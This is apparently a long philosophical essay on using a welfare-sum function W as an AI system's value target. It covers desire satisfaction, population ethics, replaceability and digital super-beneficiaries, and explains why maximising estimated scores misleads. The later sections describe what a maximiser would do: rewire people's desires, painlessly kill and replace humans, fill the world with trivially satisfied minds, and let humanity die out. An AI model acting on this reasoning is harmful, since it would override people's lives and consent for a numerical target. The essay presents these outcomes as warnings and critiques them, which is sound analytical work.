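Choo thinks that Helen benefits at fifty and Gary doesn't benefit at all, and of these views only Choo's gives both results. But using Choo's view in W would have the odd effect that we could improve people's lives by giving them desires about their own past that are already satisfied, such as a strong desire to have learned to walk.

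W compares experience and objectives at the same moment, so it best fits the view that people benefit only while they have a desire and it is satisfied. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends both this view and the awareness requirement. But the view undervalues long projects. Suppose a woman spends forty years writing a history of her town and then lives for another five. If an unfinished aim scores 0, she gets five years of satisfaction from the book, and she would have got almost none if she had died on the day she finished it. A man who only wants hot tea, and gets it every day, could have a higher lifetime total. If unfinished aims scored −1 instead, her forty years of writing would count as frustration.

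Desires about what happens after death are harder still. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines living in exile with no news of his children, whose lives go badly because of his mistakes as a parent. If one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, a theory that counts desires about one's own life implies that he is worse off, even though he never knows it. He argues that it would be strange if it mattered whether his children's lives went wrong before or after his death, since his death only ensures that he never finds out.

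W's integral ends at death, so a later failure can count only if it lowers m at some earlier time. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, defends the view that later events can affect earlier well-being in this way. Many desires take a while to satisfy, and we benefit throughout that interval, so he thinks we should also allow longer gaps between having a desire and satisfying it. Velleman finds this highly counterintuitive. When someone dies in the middle of a career, we don't say that his last years went worse and worse because he kept acquiring ambitions he would never fulfil. W can avoid the dispute by using the felt or the joint reading, since nobody experiences what happens after their death, but then it gives no weight to the failure as a parent in Parfit's example.

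### Parfit's addict

Parfit describes an addict who satisfies his craving for a joyless drug every morning but would rather not be addicted. His wish not to be addicted is weaker than the cravings, so a sum of desires weighted by strength still counts the addiction as good for him. Ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem. Someone in agony would prefer not to have such a strong desire for it to stop, but the agony is still bad for him.

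Parfit's solution was to count only global preferences. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug, and he already took the cravings into account when he formed it.

Because m is an average over desires, the addiction doesn't automatically raise W. Suppose someone's match is 0.6, and we add a satisfied craving of strength c and a frustrated wish of strength w to be free of it. The match rises only if (c − w) ÷ (c + w) is more than 0.6, so c must be more than four times w. Parfit's addict also has the craving only briefly each morning, but may wish all day that he weren't addicted. A stronger drug on a continuous drip would remove both obstacles, because he would constantly want it and be getting it.

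Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the case is possible. If the addict strongly wants the injection, knows that he is getting it, and still wants it while he is getting it, then on Parfit's own account of pleasure he enjoys it. That makes him rather like someone who craves coffee every morning and never runs out. Heathwood compares the addict's wish to be free of the drug to the guilt that a severe religious upbringing can attach to innocent pleasures. This weakens the example, but it defends W less well than it defends Heathwood's view, because an optimiser that could create cravings would still improve its score by doing so, and few of us would welcome that even if we enjoyed the results.

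Parfit's other example compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is only just worth living. At a match of 0.9, the fifty years total 45, and a life at 0.01 exceeds that total after 4,500 years. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be the better life. Heathwood argues in small steps that the longer life is better. A life that lasts twice as long and is 95% as good seems clearly better, and so does the next life, changed in the same way. After 88 steps, the match is below 0.01 and the life lasts over 10²⁸ years. If each life is better than the one before, this last life is better than the original fifty years.

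Global preferences don't obviously help, because a person who would take every step but refuse the result has inconsistent preferences. Each step is hard to reject, but nobody can imagine 10²⁸ years, so our judgements about the later steps may be no more reliable than our reluctance to accept the conclusion.

### Preferences that depend on the choice

Even global preferences can depend on which life a person leads. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines choosing between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the fiddle professionally in Sweden, where you would come to prefer whichever life you chose. With marriage, you could instead prefer being single if you married and being married if you didn't.

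He shows that two natural principles can contradict each other in such cases. The numbers below represent how strongly someone favours each of two lives, depending on which one she leads.

| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The first principle is that a life is good for her if and only if she favours it while leading it. Life 2 is therefore good for her and life 1 is not, so life 1 can't be better than life 2. The second principle is that if she would prefer the same life whichever one she led, that life is better for her. She prefers life 1 in both rows, so life 1 is better.

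Bykvist rejects the second principle. He thinks we should judge each life by how she feels about it while she is leading it, so we should compare 0 with 6 and conclude that life 2 is better. W works the same way, because m uses the objectives a being has at the time.

Heathwood describes an uncomfortable consequence of this approach. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. You would end up with more satisfied desires if you accepted, so the approach implies that accepting is better for you. Judging the offer by your present desires would avoid this result, but then the new life would be worse than your old one if you refused and better if you accepted.

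Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for you. He wouldn't choose it himself and doesn't think refusing it is irrational, because what is best for a person may not settle what she has most reason to do. A system that maximises W has no separate standard for what a person has most reason to do, so it would have no reason to respect your refusal unless forcing you lowered somebody's match.

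### Curving before or after adding

We can give priority to the worse off by applying a curve, such as a square root, to satisfaction. We then have to decide whether to apply it to moments or to whole lives, a choice we don't face with a plain sum. Suppose two lives have two periods each, one with satisfaction levels of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with 1 and 0. Both add up to 1. If we take square roots first, the steady life gets 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41, and the uneven one gets 1 + 0 = 1. If we add first and then take the square root, both get 1.

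With two people, the choice also affects how much it matters who has the good times:

| Levels in the two periods | Root of each moment, then add | Add each life, then root, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.5, 0.5; Bob 0.5, 0.5 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Ann 1, 0; Bob 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann 1, 1; Bob 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

A plain sum gives 2 in all three cases. If we apply the curve to each moment, it makes no difference whether Ann and Bob take turns or Ann has everything. If we apply it to each life's total, taking turns is better, but it makes no difference how uneven each life is. Someone mainly concerned about terrible weeks should probably curve the moments, while someone concerned about people whose whole lives are terrible should curve the totals.

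### Offsetting pain with faint pleasure

W has the same gap as the one conceded for the double integral. An AI system could make up for severe pain by keeping its victim alive long enough in a barely pleasant state. A hundred days at a level of 0.01 would make up for one day at −1. The rule against gaining at the expense of another being's lifetime total may not prevent this, because the victim's total need not be lower than it would have been with neither the pain nor the extra time. The victim would have been better off with the extra time and no pain, so the rule's effect depends on which alternative we compare with.

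"Weighing Preference Satisfaction by Sentience" says that even if later moments counted for less, enough faint pleasure could make up for the pain. That depends on how we discount. At a constant 5% a year, an endless life at 0.01 is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2 of a year at full pleasure, which can't make up for more than 73 days at −1. But discounting is hardly an improvement, because it also means that pain counts for almost nothing if it comes late enough.

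A steep curve makes pain harder to offset if we apply it to each moment before adding the moments together. If we raise the size of each level to the power 5/2 and keep its sign, offsetting one day at −1 takes 100,000 days at 0.01, or about 274 years. The victim's total still becomes positive if the AI keeps them at 0.01 for longer than that.

Some people hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for the worst suffering. We could build this into W by choosing a threshold, say −0.9, and ranking worlds first by how much time beings spend below it, using the total only to break ties. But then one second at −0.91 would be worse than a thousand years at −0.89, although the two levels feel almost the same.

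Uncertainty makes this worse. Almost anything an AI system does slightly changes the probability that somebody will suffer that badly, so options would almost never tie, and the rest of W would almost never affect a decision. The ranking also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

Velleman has a different reason for thinking that some losses can't be offset. On his view, good moments may never make up for a sufficiently bad turn in a life story. The cow in his example has no life story, so this reason wouldn't rule out offsetting its pain, however great.

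### Which clock to use

The hen's total also depends on whether we use objective or subjective time, a choice that the Global Priorities Institute agenda leaves open. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a hen experiences one and a half times as much per second as a human does. Her eighteen months then count as 27, her contribution goes from −0.225 to about −0.34, and 143 hens, rather than 214, are enough to make our total negative.

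The evidence that an hour seems longer to some animals than to others is weak. Flicker-fusion frequency, which Rethink Priorities used to adjust its welfare ranges, mainly measures vision, and an animal could see faster flashes without an hour seeming any longer to it. Anyone who took s from those ranges and then adjusted durations for subjective time for the same reason would count the difference twice.

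For digital minds, the choice of clock could matter far more. If a human-like mind with an s of 1 ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, it would have eighty years of experience in about 29 days. With an average match of 0.6, it would contribute 48 by its own clock and only 0.048 by ours. Using our clock oddly implies that running a mind in pain at half speed makes its suffering twice as bad, even though the mind would notice no difference. So subjective time seems the better choice. We couldn't measure it just by counting the computer's steps, since two programs could take different numbers of steps to produce the same experience.

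While the mind is paused, it has no experiences, so its match is 0 on the felt and joint readings. Copying it is more complicated. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) write in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that training an AI system currently takes an enormous amount of computing power, far more than running it, so a company that has enough computing power to train a model could run many instances of it.

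Suppose a mind spends forty years at a satisfaction of −0.2 per year. We then copy it, and both minds spend another forty years at 0.8. Adding up all the moments gives −8 + 32 + 32 = 56. Adding up two complete lives gives 24 + 24 = 48, because the unhappy years are counted twice. A plain sum avoids this by counting each moment once. But anyone who cares about the shape of a life, or applies a nonlinear function to lifetime totals, has to decide whether those years belong to the original's life, the copy's or both.

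If a chatbot had any welfare, it would be just as unclear what counts as its lifetime. It could be a single conversation, in which case Fletcher's extra weight for the end of a life would go to the end of every conversation. It could also be the whole period during which a company runs the model, and then the extra weight would go to the day the company shuts the model down.

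## What maximising the function would bring about

A function can rank a few ordinary policies tolerably well and still give terrible results when a system searches for its maximum. A government deciding whether to ban cages could calculate W for two or three policies and pick the one with the highest total. The options would all involve familiar beings in familiar circumstances, so a wrong weight for bees or a misplaced zero might not change the order. A system with W as its value target would instead compare every world it could bring about, including worlds nobody has thought of.

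Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrate this with a genie that will enforce any moral theory we give it throughout the universe. The genie takes its instructions literally and is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects. Given hedonistic utilitarianism, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. No existing system is that powerful, but a weaker one with the same goal would move in the same direction as far as it could. In an essay on preference utilitarianism, niplav (2023) complains that philosophers underestimate how strange the results of very strong optimisation are.

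### Four ways to raise the total

A system could raise W by improving lives, changing what beings want, creating beings or replacing them. Our human, with a match of 0.6 for 80 years, contributes 48. Giving him everything he wants would add 32, and so would making him want only what he has. Creating a second person like him would add 48, and creating one who is always satisfied would add 80. Replacing him with someone better satisfied by the same resources would add the difference between their contributions.

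Since m can't exceed 1, better circumstances and wants that are easier to satisfy can raise the total only by a limited amount. If everybody were as satisfied as he is, making them perfectly satisfied would raise humanity's total by two thirds, for lives of the same length. The formula doesn't limit the number of beings, so a maximiser with plenty of resources would probably get most of its gains from creating more of them.

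For beings who already exist, the easiest method may be to change what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine that maximised the satisfaction of human desires could probably do better by rewiring us to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by maintaining a utopia that catered to our present desires. Those desires are partly incoherent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so no utopia could satisfy them all. Rewiring us would create adaptive preferences across the whole species. The system wouldn't need to rewire new beings, because it could choose their objectives before they existed.

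### Total, average and critical-level sums

W is a total view, since it adds up the contributions of everyone who ever lives. The best-known objection to such views is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes in his wording. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living.

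Ten billion people with a match of 0.9 for 80 years contribute 720 billion to W. At a match of 0.01, each person contributes 0.8 over the same 80 years, so slightly more than 900 billion of them would produce a higher total. Arrhenius (2000) points out in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that if a theory counts animals, the larger population could be sheep. It could also be about 160 trillion barely contented hens.

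Dividing the total by the number of beings avoids this. But if everyone is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder raises the average. Maximising average W could also mean preventing perfectly content hens from hatching. If such a hen lives for 18 months, she contributes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, far less than our human's 48, so she would lower the average in a world of humans like him.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life before adding. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended one. If we subtract 10, a life worth 0.8 counts for −9.2, and no number of such lives can outweigh ten billion excellent ones. But a hundred such lives count for −920, while ten miserable lives worth −20 each count for −300 in total. On this view, adding the ten miserable people would therefore be better than adding a hundred people whose lives are slightly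 good.

Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) called the name unfair, since people who accept the view would also regret the miserable lives, but he added, "I cannot see how this view could be true." A critical level set for humans would also count every hen's life as a loss, unless the level were lowered along with s.

Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise that works like total welfare for small populations and like average welfare for large ones. Arrhenius tests it on a population of one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 gives a value of about 92, whereas adding one person with a welfare of −1 gives about 94, so the compromise also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

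### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations based only on welfare can meet all six of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
2. If adding people who are worse off than everyone already there makes things worse, adding a larger number who are worse off still is at least as bad.
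3. For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
4. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
5. Adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives.
6. An unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with a higher average.

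The proof starts with a core of people whose lives are excellent. Given condition 4, we can choose a core that is at least as good as any population of barely good lives, however large. Take four barely good levels of welfare, numbered from 4 (the best) down to 1, and a very large crowd of c people. Now compare five populations:

- P: as many people as in T, all at level 2
- Q: the core, n more excellent lives and c people at level 1
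- R: the core, n more excellent lives and one slightly bad life
- S: the core and n + 1 people at level 4
- T: the core and n + c people at level 3

P is at least as good as Q by condition 6, because P is equal and, if the crowd is large enough, has the higher average. Q is at least as good as R by condition 5, and R is at least as good as S by condition 3.

To show that S is at least as good as T, we can compare T with a population of the same size in which everyone lives at level 4. This population is no better than the core alone, because of how we chose the core, and it is at least as good as T by condition 6. So T is no better than the core. If S were worse than T, it would also be worse than the core, which means that adding the n + 1 people at level 4 would have made things worse. By condition 2, adding the larger group at level 3 would then be at least as bad, so S couldn't be worse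 than T.

Therefore P is at least as good as T. But the two are the same size and everyone in T is better off, so T is better by condition 1, which is a contradiction.

W escapes the theorem by violating condition 4 and meets the other five. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved another theorem that doesn't assume the Repugnant Conclusion is false. One of its conditions rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a large enough population of barely good lives is better than a population of excellent ones, even if the larger population also contains any number of people in terrible suffering. W implies this conclusion too. If we add a billion people with a match of −1 for 80 years to the larger population, it needs slightly more than a trillion barely good lives to score higher than the ten billion excellent ones.

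The later theorem doesn't need a complete ranking, but it does assume that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone could deny this by holding that there is a large jump somewhere between a dull life and an excellent one. W has no such jump, because 89 steps of 0.01 take m from 0.01 to 0.9.

A system that maximised W with limited resources wouldn't necessarily create vast numbers of barely good lives. It would depend on the resources each life needed. If a life at 0.9 needed less than 90 times the resources of an equally long life at 0.01, the system would add more to W by using its resources on the excellent life. The conclusion about terrible suffering is harder to avoid, because the system would accept any amount of it that produced enough satisfaction elsewhere.

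### Counting only those who will exist anyway

Creating beings would no longer raise W if we counted only those who will exist whatever the system does. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the prior existence view and uses an example from Parfit to show what it leaves out. A woman learns that if she conceives now, her child will have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without the disability. Most people think she should wait, but if she doesn't, the child can't complain of being harmed, since that child would otherwise never have existed.

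Climate policy has the same structure on a larger scale. Different policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people who suffer from a warmer climate in two centuries would not have existed under a better policy. On the prior existence view, their lives give us no reason to choose the better policy. A system that maximised this version of W could also ignore the suffering of any hen it hatched to be kept in a cage.

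Restricting W to existing preferences might not even prevent a population explosion. Niplav imagines someone who already wants as many copies as possible of that very preference to exist. A system trying to satisfy this person could fill the universe with copies of the preference. A system that served existing preferences would also have reason to stop people from changing their minds, because a stable preference tends to include a wish to keep it.

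### Replacing one being with another

In 1896, the essayist Leslie Stephen defended meat eating by saying that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Singer calls this the replaceability argument. Nothing is lost on a total view if we kill an animal painlessly and breed another that lives just as pleasantly. The argument doesn't defend factory farms, where the animals' lives are probably bad for them. Singer notes that it would also apply to humans at a similar mental level. He imagines parents ordering a clone of each newborn child, genetically altered never to develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily until somebody kills them for their organs, and the money from the organs pays for new clones.

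Adults are replaceable under W too. Suppose our human is 40, and the resources that keep him alive could support someone else at a match of 0.7. Over the next 40 years he would contribute 24 to W and the replacement 28. If we leave out grief and fear, W is higher if he is painlessly killed and replaced. His wish to go on living makes no difference on the felt or joint reading, because he never experiences its frustration.

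Singer hoped that preference utilitarianism would protect people like him, because a being that sees itself as existing over time can want to go on living, and killing it frustrates that desire. A being without that desire, if killed, loses only experiences that another being could have instead. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh the desire to live, newly created preferences should also be able to outweigh it.

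Singer replied that creating a preference and then satisfying it isn't in itself good. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared a new preference to a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit, so a replacement's satisfied preferences can't make up for the frustrated wish of the person who died.

By the same reasoning, the pill in Heathwood's story of the billionaire is of little value, because giving people new desires just to satisfy them does no good.

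### When a new satisfied preference adds nothing

*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) defends the general claim behind Singer's ledger, that having a satisfied preference and not having the preference at all are equally good. Fehige calls this antifrustrationism. The forum post *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* gives one argument for this view, that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it.

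Fehige's view removes a serious problem for theories on which it is good for someone to gain new desires and have them satisfied. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (W. Hemmerich, 2023) argues that such theories have trouble with desires that are trivially satisfied. Niplav describes one way to exploit such a theory, which is to select embryos for a strong wish to have been born. The resulting people would satisfy the wish simply by existing, though they might be no happier than anyone else. At the extreme, the being that most wants to exist might look more like a tiny web of diamond than a person, and if Fehige is right, creating such beings achieves nothing.

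A severe problem with his view, though, is that no life can contribute more than 0. If our human's match of 0.6 comes from satisfying 80% of his desires and frustrating 20%, then counting only the frustrations gives −0.2 × 80 = −16, so it would have been better if he had never been born. The same is true of anyone with a single frustrated desire. Since an empty world scores 0, a maximiser would have reason to kill everyone painlessly, as Muehlhauser and Helm expect of a machine that minimises suffering.

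To avoid this consequence of his ledger, Singer gave weight to values that don't depend on preferences, such as pleasure. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that this brings replaceability back. If a child's future pleasure can outweigh the child's unsatisfied desires, enough pleasure in new lives can also outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living. Singer could prevent this by holding that no amount of pleasure outweighs a frustrated preference, but then it would be wrong to have children.

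McMahan rejects the ledger view, on which satisfying a desire only brings us back to zero. That view fits thirst, which matters only if we are going to stay alive. But other desires, such as wanting to raise a family or finish a book, give us reasons to stay alive. We are born without these desires and acquire them as we grow up, so if satisfying them only brought us back to zero, nobody could be better than neutral as far as preferences are concerned. His position seems right as an account of what is good for people, but it brings back the reason to create large numbers of satisfied beings.

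### Super-beneficiaries

Digital minds could make creation far more productive. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, most of which correspond to a term in W.

| Path | How digital minds could exceed humans | Where it enters W |
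|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Software copies itself as fast as hardware allows | number of beings |
| Cost of living | They need no food, housing or transport | number of beings |
| Subjective speed | They could think thousands of times faster | length of life, by the mind's own clock |
| Hedonic skew | Boredom and tolerance need not wear pleasure down | m |
| Hedonic range | They could feel more intense pleasure | s |
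| Inexpensive preferences | They could want things that are trivially easy to supply | m |
| Preference strength | They could want things more strongly | s, if it represents strength |
| Objective goods | They could have more knowledge or deeper friendships | only if they want them |
| Mind scale | They could be much smaller or larger than we are | f(s) |

The argument for a greater hedonic range comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure, and designers of digital minds needn't copy that imbalance. The effect of mind scale depends on the exponent α, as it does whenever resources are fixed.

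The simplest way to maximise W is through preferences that are easy to satisfy. A mind could want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want somebody to press a certain red button at least once. W would also require the mind to be sentient and, on the joint reading, to know about the stars, but neither requirement makes the preference much harder to satisfy.

Suppose, as Shulman and Bostrom do for illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life. If the digital minds had an s of 1 and were always satisfied, while the human stayed at 0.6, they would add 200 times as much to W, even without feeling anything more intensely than we do.

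### How many digital minds there may be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems that have enough of five observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. He doesn't claim that these systems feel anything, so we can't put his numbers into W without a separate estimate of s.

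One of his estimates starts from demand for particular uses, and the other from the supply of computer chips. In the median case, most of the minds are products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. He expects demand for such products to limit the number of minds more than computing power does. A system that maximised W wouldn't depend on customers, so its limit would be much closer to what the hardware could support.

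Some of Shiller's analyses also weight systems by how "minded" they are. He scores each of the five traits from 1 to 3, adds up the scores and squares the total, because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A system with a total of 10 therefore counts about twice as much as one with 7. Without the squaring, it would count only about 1.4 times as much.

### Competition between humans and digital minds

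If super-beneficiaries exist, every unit of energy that goes to a human could increase W more if it went to them instead. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian view implies we should transfer everything to them and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. Nicholas Agar has argued that this gives us a reason never to create such beings.

Less extreme principles also cause problems. If digital minds had an equal claim to a universal basic income and could copy themselves freely, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If they had equal votes, they could outvote humans on property laws.

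Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Measured by total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be over 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. Shulman and Bostrom recommend making the split more likely. They also recommend avoiding the efficient production of misery, even if humans have to give something up.

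Shulman and Bostrom also suggest rules that we might accept if we could copy ourselves at will. Anyone who wanted to create a new mind might have to set aside enough money to support it, or obtain a permit under a quota. People who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. To keep such rules in force, we could create a large majority of digital minds that wanted to uphold them. Shulman and Bostrom see a possible objection to engineering minds to consent, but they note that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences or other.

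A system that maximised W would reject the split, because giving the last 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries would also raise W more. Any protection for humans would have to come from a rule outside W. We could try to reduce the conflict by designing digital minds whose satisfaction depends on human flourishing, but a maximiser would create such minds only if no others could be satisfied with fewer resources.

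Serious arguments suggest that a future with few or no humans could be good. Many views that value creating good lives imply that failing to create super-beneficiaries would waste most of the future's potential. Impartiality was part of W's appeal, so dropping it as soon as humans stop being the main beneficiaries would be awkward. Strange goals also don't make a mind's satisfaction worthless, since an AI's desire for paperclips isn't obviously sillier than a person's desire for a luxury watch.

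This argument supports sharing resources with digital minds more strongly than it supports giving them everything. Letting humanity die out would be irreversible, and the gain depends on digital minds being sentient and satisfied, which nobody knows how to confirm. If they felt nothing, they would add nothing to W, however high the system's estimate of it was.

### Why the highest score is misleading

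Even if the estimates of W are right on average, the estimate for the option that wins will usually be too high. Suppose an option's measured value is its true value plus an error. The two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and equal variance, and each option's value and error are independent of every other option's. For an option with measured value x, the expected error is

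E[error | measured value = x] = x × Var(error) ÷ (Var(true value) + Var(error)) = x/2

This applies to the winner as well, so on average half its measured score is error. The winner usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it is overrated.

The table shows the average result of picking the highest score, in standard deviations of true value. In the last column, one option in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1.

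| Options searched | Measured score of winner | True value of winner | True value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

With ordinary errors, searching more options still leads to better choices. The system could correct its estimates by halving every score, without changing which option wins. With rare large errors, searching helps at first, but once it covers enough options, a badly overrated one nearly always wins, and its true value is close to the average of all the options.

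Errors in f are likely to be this more dangerous kind, because they grow as minds become less like ours. If the true exponent is 1 and the system uses 1.1, a hen's weight is only 11% too low, but a mind with an s of 1,000 gets twice the weight it should, and one with an s of a million gets four times the weight it should. The system would tend to choose the minds it overweights most.

Copying makes this worse, because a mistake about one program applies to every copy of it. Suppose a program feels nothing but the system gives it an s of 0.001. A trillion copies with a match of 1 would then score as much each year as a billion perfectly satisfied humans. Since the copies' true value is zero, all of the winning score would be error, not just half.

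The evidence for m comes from beings in ordinary conditions, and a system could make that evidence meaningless by changing the conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that if developers defined satisfaction as a high reward signal, a powerful machine could build trillions of tiny minds and raise each one's signal as high as it could. The limits on m cap the error for any one being at 2, but that is enough to reverse the sign. Behaviour alone can't distinguish what a being wants from its opposite, so a system could fill the world with minds it scored at 1 whose true match was −1.

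## Whether the function can stand for human values, and what could replace it

Suppose a system could calculate W without any error. Most people would still hesitate to let it maximise W, because they care about more than how well lives go. The argument that W can't stand for human values runs roughly as follows:

1. People value some things besides the welfare of sentient beings, such as rights, fairness, truth and their attachments to particular people.
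2. These things have no weight of their own in W. They count only if they change some being's match.
3. A maximiser gives up any amount of something that has no weight for the smallest gain in something that has.
4. So whenever welfare conflicts with these other values, maximising W sacrifices them.

The claim about maximisers is hard to dispute, and conflicts between W and human values are easy to find. If a thousand people all have a match of 0.6, W rises slightly when half of them move to 1 and the other half drop to 0.21. If a father can save either his daughter or a stranger's child who is likely to be a little happier, saving the stranger's child scores higher on W unless the father's grief makes up the difference. W also rises when somebody painlessly kills a contented man of forty to make room for a slightly more contented one.

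A defender might say that W includes these values because they are among people's objectives. If Ann wants the world to be fair, an unfair world lowers her match, at least if she knows about it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern how a person's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which also reflect the person's moral views. The sum leaves out fairness if m covers only welfare preferences, and if m also covers moral views, W counts satisfying them as a benefit to the people who hold them.

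This has odd results. Suppose freeing a caged hen raises her match from −0.5 to 0.5 for the eighteen months of her life. With an s of 0.3, that adds 0.45 to W. If a thousand people want her to be free, and knowing she is free raises each person's match by 0.001 over the same period, they add 1.5. Their approval counts more than three times as much as the hen's freedom. If the same people liked the thought of her in a cage, W would favour the cage. W was supposed to protect hens from human indifference, but this version makes their treatment depend on human opinion again.

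### The reply that W states what is good

A better reply is that W is meant to state what is good, not what people value, and people have been wrong about what is good before. An AI system aligned with respectable opinion in 1879 might have upheld the privileges of birth and of the male sex, as Edgeworth did.

This seems right but incomplete. Our reasons for believing anything like W are moral judgements, such as the judgement that a hen's pain matters even though she isn't human. If such judgements are good evidence, so is the judgement that it would be wrong to kill the man of forty. The defender needs a reason to trust the first judgement and discount the second. There is an obvious reason to discount the judgement that hens don't matter, because people profit from believing it. It is harder to find a similar bias behind the belief that we shouldn't kill people and replace them.

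Even a convincing general argument wouldn't settle which function to use, because "W" refers to a large family of functions with different readings of m, exponents, clocks and zero points. Soil animals outweigh humanity under some of these functions but not others, so the functions can't all be correct accounts of what is good.

The defender also has to explain why a developer may impose W on people who reject it, because a theory can be true without giving anyone the authority to enforce it. A true theory of what is good may also be a bad goal to give an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that philosophers distinguish standards of rightness, which determine what makes an act right, from decision procedures, which are ways of choosing what to do. If W were the correct standard, we would want whatever procedure led to the highest W in practice. Maximising estimated W probably isn't that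 procedure, because a search for the highest estimate tends to find errors in the estimates.

### Three choices that a designer can't avoid

Another way to avoid imposing a theory would be to build a system that learns everybody's values and acts on the combination. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this doesn't relieve designers of ethical decisions, because society has no single combined view for a system to discover. What a system finds depends on three choices, and W needs them too:

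| Choice | For a system that learns society's values | For W |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: who counts | Whose views the system includes | Which beings get an s above 0 |
| Measurement: how to identify their views or interests | Votes, purchases, surveys, behaviour or brain scans | The evidence for m and s |
| Aggregation: how to combine them | A voting rule or some kind of average | The function f and the sum |

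Designers can't "let the AI figure it out", as Baum puts it, because the AI needs a procedure for doing so, and that procedure already contains answers. He compares this to voting on who gets to vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Standing matters a great deal for farm animals. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum expects they may eventually do most of this work. A robot that learned its values only from people could continue the present treatment of hens, or make it worse if it replaced a sympathetic farmhand and followed management's priorities instead. If it learned from the hens as well, it might find ways to treat them better without reducing egg production, or it might conclude that it should let them go.

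Baum's example of measurement is a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The studies found discount rates from −6% a year to infinity, depending largely on the method. At −6%, a benefit fifty years from now counts for about 22 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. People also act in ways they disagree with. A self-driving car would learn different things from an environmentalist who drives too fast, depending on whether it recorded her driving or asked her how people should drive.

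Hens can't answer questions, so someone has to interpret their behaviour or speak for them. The designer then has to decide whom to trust to represent the hens, and how to find out what that representative thinks.

Aggregation can fail even when everybody's views are known. Suppose three people vote on the future of battery cages:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
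| Ann | Ban cages | Enlarge them | Leave them alone |
| Bob | Enlarge them | Leave them alone | Ban cages |
| Carol | Leave them alone | Ban cages | Enlarge them |

(Carol thinks larger cages would cost a lot and achieve little.) One majority prefers a ban to larger cages, another prefers larger cages to the present ones, and a third prefers the present cages to a ban. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Counting how strongly people feel can break the cycle, but that requires a common unit for strength of feeling. Some people also hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, adding up their views means overruling at least one of them or treating an absolute conviction as merely a strong one.

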